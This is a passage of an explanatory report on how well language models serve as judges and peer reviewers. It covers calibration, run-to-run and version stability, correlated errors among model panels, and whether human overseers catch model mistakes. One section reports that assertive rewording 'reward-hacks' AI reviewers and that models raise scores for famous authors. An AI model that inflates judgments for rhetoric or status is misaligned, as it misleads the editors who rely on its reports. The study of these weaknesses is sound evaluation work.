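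Suppose a judge gives each of 100 claims a 90% probability of being right, and 75 prove right. The gap is 15 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared error. Each of the 75 right claims has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the 25 wrong ones has 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is 0.21. A judge who gave 75% every time would have scored 0.1875.

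The table compares judges A and B with two others who assess the same 100 claims. The last column, AUROC, measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

| Judge | Probabilities given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all claims | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
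| B | 75% for all claims | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| C | 95% for 60 claims (57 right), 45% for 40 claims (18 right) | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.82 |
| D | 60% for the same 60 claims, 10% for the same 40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.82 |

Judge B is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help an editor choose which claims to check. Judge D sorts the claims as well as C does, yet has the same Brier score as someone who answers 50% every time. An editor who knew D's record could correct its numbers by reading 60% as 95% and 10% as 45%, but no such conversion would help with B.

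The Brier score reflects both properties, so we can't tell from a bad score which one is poor. But a judge gets the best expected Brier score by stating its honest belief. The ECE doesn't reward honesty in this way, and it also changes with the choice of bins.

### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any chatbot and, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, takes only a single generation. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on text teaches a model how confident people sound, which is no guide to how often its own answers are right. The percentages are also coarse, and an editor cannot use them to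 rank criticisms that all have the same one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers to four-choice questions a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

**Token probabilities.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A tester can ask "Is the above answer correct?" and read the probability of "True". This requires only one short extra question, but companies often don't give users access to these probabilities for their leading models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human feedback distorts them. The probability of a long answer's text depends on its wording as well as on whether it is true. A correct criticism of the walking study could be worded in hundreds of ways,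 each with a low probability.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a 2023 finding that, for models trained to follow instructions, asking a model how confident it is can work better than reading its token probabilities. Both methods may still be too unreliable to warn readers of wrong answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes an experiment that ranked a model's answers by confidence, using both methods and the probability of the whole text, and reworded the least confident answers to sound unsure. This did not help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, because the models' confidence often failed to show when they were wrong.

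**Repeated answers.** A tester can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, which takes ten times the computation. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this for each factual claim in a long answer. This suits a review, because one overall number would be little help in judging ten separate criticisms.

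Simple counting fails when the answers are free text, because two runs seldom use the same words. *Semantic entropy* solves this by first grouping the answers by meaning, usually with another model that checks whether each answer implies the other:

Semantic entropy = −sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × log₂(share of answers in the group)

Suppose a model names the worst flaw in the walking study ten times, wording it differently each time. Seven answers mean that the patients chose their own group, two that the follow-up was too short, and one that the sample was too small. The entropy over these three meanings is 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 if they all meant different things. Treating every wording as a separate answer would also give 3.32. Grouping the answers by meaning takes extra computation, since ten answers form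 45 pairs to compare.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly won't reveal an error that it makes every time. In the CONSORT tests, models often took a description of how researchers had generated the random sequence as evidence that they had concealed it. A model that did so in all ten runs would have perfect agreement and a semantic entropy of zero. Asking models from several companies helps somewhat, but the models often raise the same criticisms and may share the same mistakes. To find a consistent error, someone has to compare the answers with an outside record of the correct answers.

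### What recent tests found

The largest recent test on scientific questions, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), involved almost exactly judge D's problem. It turned published data into 96,000 biological hypotheses for training models and 6,000 for testing them. One type of hypothesis states that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 related experimental results, such as the same drug's effect in other cells, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. It does not see the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, whose result determines the correct answer.

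| Model | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | no better than 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | no better than 0.25 |
| Ibis0 (classifier version) | 0.820 | 0.177 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 could therefore rank hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. On average the probabilities were too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. But giving a hypothesis 10% when 35% would be right is also overconfidence that it is false.

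The test itself may explain some of this, because the researchers chose hypotheses so that half were true, although the original data are lopsided. Most drugs probably leave most genes unchanged, so a low starting probability would be sensible in a real laboratory. However, telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

The models also changed their probabilities too much after each new result. When Qwen3, an open model, answered without reasoning first, its updates in log-odds were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 also overreacted, but less. On the drug data, Opus 5 gave more weight to genome-wide summaries, which bear only indirectly on the hypothesis, than to specific measurements. A reviewer with the same habit might let one striking figure in a paper outweigh the rest of the evidence.

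Training improved calibration a good deal. Igoe and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Edison Scientific, trained Qwen3 on 96,000 of these forecasting exercises, with a penalty based on the Brier score or a similar rule. The resulting model, Ibis0, comes in three versions, and the two that state a probability in words were the best calibrated. When the researchers left one of the three areas of biology out of the training, the model's calibration carried over to that area but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. Half of the hypotheses in every area were true, so the model may just have learned to centre its answers on 50%.

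On general questions, some models do much better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. A model that guessed at random among the four options and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. (Judge B's score is the same only because 0.25 × 0.75 equals 0.75 × 0.25.) Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 0.103, but five models scored worse than 0.1875, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

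A volunteer who answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each, scored 0.105, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.103. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemini, so the volunteer's confidence must have been more informative. If each had stated their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Knowing which questions were harder therefore improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by 0.040. However, one person is a very small sample, and a quarter of the questions were easy to recognise as guesses.

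Earlier research usually found models overconfident, as Flash-Lite was here, but Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. An editor therefore cannot correct for miscalibration by subtracting the same number of points from every model's stated confidence.

In claim checking, a model can be confident in a verdict but give weak reasons for it. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) reports a test on biomedical claims that treated disagreement among votes from different models and prompts as a sign of uncertainty. In all three datasets, the votes split more over claims that the evidence contradicted than over claims it supported. But even when the votes agreed on a label, the evidence a model offered could be incomplete or missing from the source. An editor who has to justify a decision needs sound evidence as well as the label.

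The evidence on models' confidence when finding errors in papers is older and more limited. In SPOT, which tests whether models can find errors that authors had admitted, confidence was uniformly low. Son and colleagues saw full confidence in only two of 498 combinations of model and paper. Low confidence was reasonable for models that found so few of the errors, but it was only weakly related to success, so an editor could not have used it to decide which complaints to believe. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for current models. Such a measurement would require experts to check every complaint, because a correct complaint that is missing from the answer key would make a model look overconfident.

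### Letting the model decide only when it is sure

A model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out. Igoe and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models to choose the next experiment. Ibis0 chose no better than the other models when asked directly. But when the researchers used its probabilities to calculate which experiment should reduce uncertainty most, the first experiment selected this way gave about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice by GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

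People usually act on a model's confidence through *selective judgment*, in which the model decides cases where its confidence is above a threshold and a person decides the rest. Raising the threshold should reduce errors but give people more work. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) applies this trade-off to fact-checking.

Suppose a journal uses a model to judge 1,000 citations and wants at most 10% of the model's judgments to be wrong. The journal accepts every judgment with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

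| Stated confidence | Judgments | Errors implied by the confidence | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 400 | 40 | 100 |
| 70% | 400 | a person decides | a person decides |

The journal expects 42 errors in 600 decisions, or 7%, and gets 116, or 19%. It can still meet its target by accepting only the judgments in which the model states 99% confidence, of which 8% are wrong, but people then have to check 800 citations instead of 400. This works because the model discriminates, meaning that its more confident judgments are wrong less often. If 19% of the judgments had been wrong at both confidence levels, no threshold would have brought the error rate down to 10%.

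The journal can find the right threshold only by checking many past judgments against known answers. If it checked 200 judgments with a stated confidence of 99% and found 16 errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%.

Developers and users can also correct a model's stated probabilities. Igoe and colleagues fitted a formula that makes them more accurate, which brought calibration close to that of Ibis0 but left the ranking of the hypotheses unchanged. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* mentions two other methods. Temperature scaling makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. Conformal methods give a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The set might be only "supported" for a clear case, and both "supported" and "unsupported" for a doubtful one. All three methods need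 cases with known answers, and new cases have to resemble those.

A change in the error rate is enough to make a model's corrected confidence inaccurate. Suppose a model gives some papers in a test set a 90% probability of containing a serious error, and 90% of them do contain one, which is odds of 9 to 1. If half the papers in the test set have serious errors, the starting odds were 1 to 1. At a journal where only 5% of papers have serious errors, the starting odds are 1 to 19, so the odds for the same kind of paper would be 9 to 19. Only 32% of those papers would contain a serious error, but the model would still give them a 90% probability unless it adjusted for the journal's error rate.

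The meaning of a promised error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that guarantees a level of agreement with people by passing uncertain cases on. Trained appraisers often disagree with each other on risk-of-bias ratings, so a model could reach that level of agreement and still be wrong about many trials.

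Selective judgment also leaves the model's confident errors unchecked, because a person reviews only the cases in which the model is unsure. A journal can estimate how many of these errors there are by also sending a person a random sample of the confident judgments. The sample should include approvals, since authors will complain about a false accusation but nobody is likely to report an error that the model missed.

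### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should handle uncertainty. The first version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, listed "Express uncertainty" and "Assume an objective point of view" among the default behaviours, according to Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The current version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026, groups its guidance under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America summarises in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

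In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", which violates the document's honesty norms.

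Under the constitution, Claude's uncertainty should fit the evidence, and Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. A model that sincerely reported a badly mistaken belief would meet only the second requirement. Calibration tests compare stated confidence with the truth, so they measure the first.

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not meet the standards set for them. OpenAI says current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Askell and Carlsmith write that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. The test results support this. Opus 4.6 was among the best on general questions but still underconfident, and neither Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol gave probabilities for the biological hypotheses that could be relied on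 as stated.

There seems to be no published test of whether models disagree with scientific authorities when the evidence justifies it. Researchers could run one by asking models some questions on which an official body's position fitted the evidence and some on which it did not, each with and without stating that position. A well-calibrated model should give the position some weight, because official bodies are often right, but less when the model has strong evidence against it. Counting only the disagreements would be misleading, because a model that contradicted every authority would be right every time the official body was wrong.

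## Does the verdict stay the same when only the run, the wording or the model changes?

Two editors who give the same paper to the same model can get different scores, because a language model generates text partly at random. Rewording the paper or updating the model may also change the score. *Stability* is how far the verdict stays the same when the study itself has not changed.

### Measuring stability

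*Exact agreement* is the share of papers that get the same score in every run. The *within-paper standard deviation* shows how far the scores of one paper typically lie from their average. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, relates that variation to the differences between papers:

ICC = variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance within papers)

An ICC near 1 means the scores differ almost entirely because the papers differ, and an ICC of 0 means the scores differ only by chance. In this invented example, two judges each score four papers three times, on a scale from 1 to 10.

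| | Judge E | Judge F |
|---|---|---|
| Walking study (invalid) | 8, 8, 8 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Trial that lost half its patients (invalid) | 7, 7, 7 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Sound trial | 5, 5, 5 | 7, 8, 7 |
| Sound laboratory study | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 7 |
| Exact agreement | 100% | 0% |
| Within-paper standard deviation | 0 | 0.58 |
| ICC | 1 | 0.95 |

Judge E is more stable than Judge F by every measure, but it scores both invalid studies above both sound ones. Judge F never gives a paper the same score all three times, yet it separates the sound studies from the invalid ones every time. A judge that gave each paper a 6 or a 7 at random would have about the same within-paper standard deviation as F, but an expected ICC of 0.

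A verdict can also be more stable than the score behind it. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the 11,513 scored submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference three times from their abstracts. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.417. But with the acceptance threshold at 6, the model rejected only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. It accepted almost everything, so its verdict can hardly have changed between runs. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and abstracts contain little to criticise, so this is weak evidence about current LLM reviewers.

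### Running the same model again

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested whether models repeat their own scores. They had several models review each of 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, the steadiest model, gave the same score all ten times to 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the share was in the low thirties. All ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

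Requiring identical scores from all ten runs is a demanding standard. If each run had a 5.5% chance of differing from a paper's usual score, any two runs would agree about 90% of the time, but only 57% of papers would get the same score in all ten. Voss counts even a one-point change between two reviews of the same paper as a basic failure. That seems too strict, because the change affects the decision only if the acceptance threshold falls between the two scores.

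A model that gives more consistent overall grades can be less consistent in the judgments behind them. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used models to grade AI agents' research papers against detailed checklists that scientists had approved. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade in all four runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. But Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual checklist items. This can happen when a paper must pass every item to pass overall. A grader that marks five items as failed in each run gives the same overall grade even if the five items change, while a grader that changes its judgment on only one item can change the grade. An editor who wants to act on a particular objection should therefore check whether that objection recurs across runs, as well as whether the grade does.

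Human reviewers disagree with each other much more than two runs of one model do. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers who scored the same paper on a scale with steps of two points. Only 33.9% of the pairs gave the same score, and 19.7% differed by four points or more. *APRES* (2026) ran a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments and found that committees of AI reviewers were also more consistent than human committees. The paper concludes that the AI process gives a more reliable signal of quality, but Judge E would have passed the same test.

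These comparisons are also uneven, because they compare a model with itself but a person with someone else. The human equivalent of a second run would be one referee reviewing the same paper twice without remembering the first time, which is hard to arrange. Two different people are more like two different models, which disagree a good deal. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. Two reviews by the same language model differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, depending on the model. But the average rating ranged from 3.95 for the harshest reviewer to 8.43 for the most generous, and the correlation between two reviewers' rankings of the papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the pair.

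*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found no sign that a model's scores vary most on the papers that experts dispute. The correlation between the spread of simulated reviewers' scores and the spread of human scores was −0.27 for 30 NeurIPS papers and 0.05 for 30 ICLR papers. The sample is small, but on this evidence, matching AI scores do not mean that experts would agree about a paper.

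### Rewording the paper or naming its authors

Rewriting a paper can raise the score an AI reviewer gives it. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers with no new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and AI reviewer.

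That is no larger than the difference between two runs of some models. But differences between runs go in both directions and cancel out over many papers, while rewriting raised scores much more often than it lowered them. Authors can therefore use rewriting to raise their scores, and other kinds of manipulation are possible too.

Improved clarity does not seem to justify the higher scores. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a paper more readable, but most of the changes they found were stylistic, such as more emphatic words and more hedging. The more substantive edits were mostly new interpretations that the experiments did not support, so a reviewer judging validity should have marked those papers down.

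Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested which features of the writing affect the score. They had language models rewrite 120 papers to be more or less assertive, broad, formal and so on, with instructions to preserve the findings. Five AI reviewers then scored the versions. More cautious claims of novelty lowered the score by 0.35 points on average, and more assertive ones raised it by 0.19. Giving the reported comparisons less emphasis lowered it by 0.30 points, and giving them more raised it by 0.29. Simpler or more sophisticated language made almost no difference. The effects varied between reviewers, and some rewrites raised one reviewer's score but lowered another's.

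The penalty for caution is a particular problem when judging validity. Replacing "the group halves the risk" with "members had half as many heart attacks" would give the walking study a conclusion that its evidence supports. A reviewer who checked conclusions against evidence should prefer the cautious version, or at least not mark it down. However, software confirmed only that structural elements such as citations, equations and code survived the rewriting, so some versions may have changed in meaning as well as tone.

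The wording of the review instructions can affect a model's scores more than the wording of the paper. Li and colleagues found that a strict version lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, several times the average effect of any change in rhetoric. Two journals that use the same model with different instructions therefore cannot compare its scores.

Many models also give higher ratings when they are told that an author is famous. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the abstracts and introductions of 600 ICLR papers and described each paper's author as a less established researcher, a mid-career one, or "a senior researcher well known in the field" with over 100,000 citations. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as famous rather than less established. Claude Opus 5 raised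 its ratings by 0.5 points on a scale with steps of two, which is the same as moving one paper in four up a step. When the models also received the main text, the average gap across all five was still 0.32.

Human reviewers show a similar tendency. In the records of more than 18,000 ICLR submissions, Zhao and colleagues found that human ratings rose more steeply with the authors' standing if a public preprint had made their names easy to find. The extra rise was 0.06 to 0.19 points from the lowest to the highest reputation. This is probably an overestimate, because authors who post preprints tend to come from better-known institutions. The result also does not show that models are more biased than people, because the models were told about the author, while the referees would have had to look the names up.

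Removing authors' names is an easy remedy for new manuscripts but may fail for papers that are already public. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers whose decisions were known. The model named a first author for 27, all correctly. An older version, Opus 4.6, reported recognising 11 of the papers with known decisions and accepted all 11. At its usual acceptance rate, it would have accepted about five. A test on published papers may therefore measure a model's memory of their reputation as well as its judgment.

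### Replacing the model with a newer version

A journal that has tested one version of a model may find that the next behaves very differently. Guo had 20 models review the same 24 ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, before the conference made its decisions. The review form asks for a rating from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance.

| Reviewer | Share of ratings that favoured acceptance |
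|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% each |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Larger random samples confirmed the drop. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 on 183 submissions, and by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 submissions. Chance variation between runs cannot explain the drop, because rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five of the 24 papers, while changing the version changed it on 15 to 17, always from accept to reject. OpenAI's models were steadier and never accepted more than 29% of the papers.

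Even when Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that they should rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%.

Much of the change in verdicts comes from the criticisms. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and asked each version to rate the papers from the criticisms alone. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer version's lowered the share of accepted papers by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older Opus. Another model checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from the older version. So the extra weaknesses seem to be mostly real, but this check doesn't show whether they justify rejecting so many papers. Guo plans to compare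 the verdicts with the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026, though those decisions also reflect novelty and importance.

The models' rankings of the papers changed less than their verdicts did. On another 57 papers, the rankings by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. If a conference used a model to pick the top 30%, a new version would therefore change the list of accepted papers somewhat, but less than if the conference accepted everything above a fixed score.

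### Why nine judges can be worth two

If single models are unreliable, an editor might ask several and take a vote. A vote usually corrects one model's mistake if the models' errors are independent, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

The *effective number of votes* expresses the difference. Suppose k judges are equally accurate, and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is r. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k times the variance for one judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times as large. Setting the two equal gives:

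effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges and a correlation r of 0.44, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2. The result approaches 1/r as judges are added, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would count as no more than 2.3 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such correlations for nine models from seven developers. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. When the models instead chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44.

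A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had been equally accurate but made independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 94%, and all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one pair. They were all wrong on 51. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

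Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, on which the 100 people disagreed. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test used short sentences, which are far simpler than papers.

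Running one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by the same model, again on general judging tasks. By the formula, five such votes would be worth between just over 1 and 1.4 independent votes. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

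A December 2026 study of 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences found a similar pattern. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues combined reviews by eight models from different developers. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. That is respectable scoring for a conference that assigns three or four reviewers to a paper. The panel did worse at criticism. Its eight reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified, although the study gave no credit for weaknesses that only the models had found.

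Letting the models read each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei's team also asked nine models to make the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they worked from AI reviews and on 5.8% when they worked from the human reviews. The human reviews had an advantage because the conferences had based their decisions on them. Even so, a unanimous verdict from nine models is much weaker evidence than nine separate opinions would be.

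### What averaging removes

The error in an AI score has one part that changes with every run, one that is specific to the model, such as Opus 5.5's harsh scoring, and one that all the models share. Suppose every model scores the walking study two points too high because it overlooks how the patients joined. Suppose also that the model-specific errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and the random errors between runs have a standard deviation of 0.5.

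| Scores averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Error shared by all models |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one model | 1.12 | +2 |
| Ten runs of one model | 1.01 | +2 |
| One run of each of ten models | 0.35 | +2 |

Averaging ten runs of one model removes nearly all of the variation between runs but does not change the model's own bias. Averaging scores from ten models reduces both. The error that all the models share stays at two points however many scores the editor collects, and because the average varies less, the wrong answer looks more certain.

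Averaging scores improves reliability more for human reviewers than for models because more of the humans' disagreement is individual. Huang and Zhou calculated an ICC of 0.327 for a single ICLR reviewer and 0.663 for the average of the roughly four reviewers each paper receives. Baumann and colleagues argue against replacing human reviewers because people's errors partly cancel, while models share theirs. In their data, the scores of different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

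People share errors too, so the contrast is one of degree. Reviewers favour well-known authors, and most of the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed the same biased randomisation. A model's low agreement with people also doesn't prove it wrong, because reviewers often disagree with each other. Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one ICLR reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that the best models now predict a typical reviewer's opinion at least as well as another reviewer does.

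A person can still add more to a panel than another model would. Nine models with Kohli's average correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding any number of similar models could never raise that above 2.56. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.62 if all ten votes counted equally, and to 3.18 if the editor gave the person's vote the best weight. People's errors are partly related to those of models, so the true gain would be smaller, and smaller still if the person read the AI reviews before forming an opinion.

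## Do people catch a model's errors when they oversee it?

Human oversight improves a model's verdicts only if the overseer notices when one is wrong. Suppose a journal's AI reviewer reads the walking study, praises its statistics and recommends minor revision, and an editor approves the recommendation. The editor formally made the decision, but at least five things determine whether they could have caught the mistake.

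The editor needs enough knowledge to see that patients who choose their own group may differ from the start. They also need time, because someone with 40 reports to approve in a morning may read only the summaries. Fabricated references have reached journals even though referees could have looked them up. The editor needs access to the evidence, because the AI review may not mention how the patients joined their groups. They need a view of their own, because an editor who has just read that the analysis is sound may read the paper looking for confirmation. They also need the power to overrule the software. If they must justify disagreeing with it in writing, but not agreeing, they have a strong reason not to use that power.

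### Experts who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The editor of the walking study makes a commission error by approving the recommendation, and an omission error by not asking how the patients joined because the AI review raised no concern about it. Most experiments give people wrong advice and so mainly measure commission errors, but omission errors may be the bigger danger in reviewing, where models often overlook what a report leaves out.

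Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
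|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Real products may be wrong less often than this invented one, or in more obvious ways.

Doctors also follow language models too readily. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so such training did not fully protect them.

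The trial had no group that worked without the model, so part of the gap may have come from good advice raising the other group's scores. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did measure their accuracy without AI, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations from the system do not reliably help. Checking is often hard in scientific reviewing. For example, confirming an AI reviewer's statement that a trial concealed its random sequence requires searching the paper and its protocol, which takes much longer than reading the statement.

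People also seem poor at noticing when a model has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose overall, with 65 students improving and 26 getting worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers had improved.

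Better models may make overseers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI system examined applications less closely and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If editors behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as those errors become rarer.

One trial in real clinics found no sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying. But a physician who accepts a correct assessment from the chatbot writes much the same note as one who reaches it alone, so the comparison could miss physicians occasionally accepting a wrong one. The physicians also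 met the patients, so they had evidence besides the chatbot's assessment.

### When the pair does worse than the better of the two

An overseer can also make a model's verdicts worse by overruling it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how often people and AI do better together by pooling 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

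| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both analyses therefore found that AI usually helps people, but that the combination falls short of whichever would have done better alone.

The 2024 analysis shows where the losses occur. When the AI was better than the people, adding a person reduced performance relative to the AI alone (g = −0.54). When the people were better, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). One set of experiments used the same design for two very different tasks:

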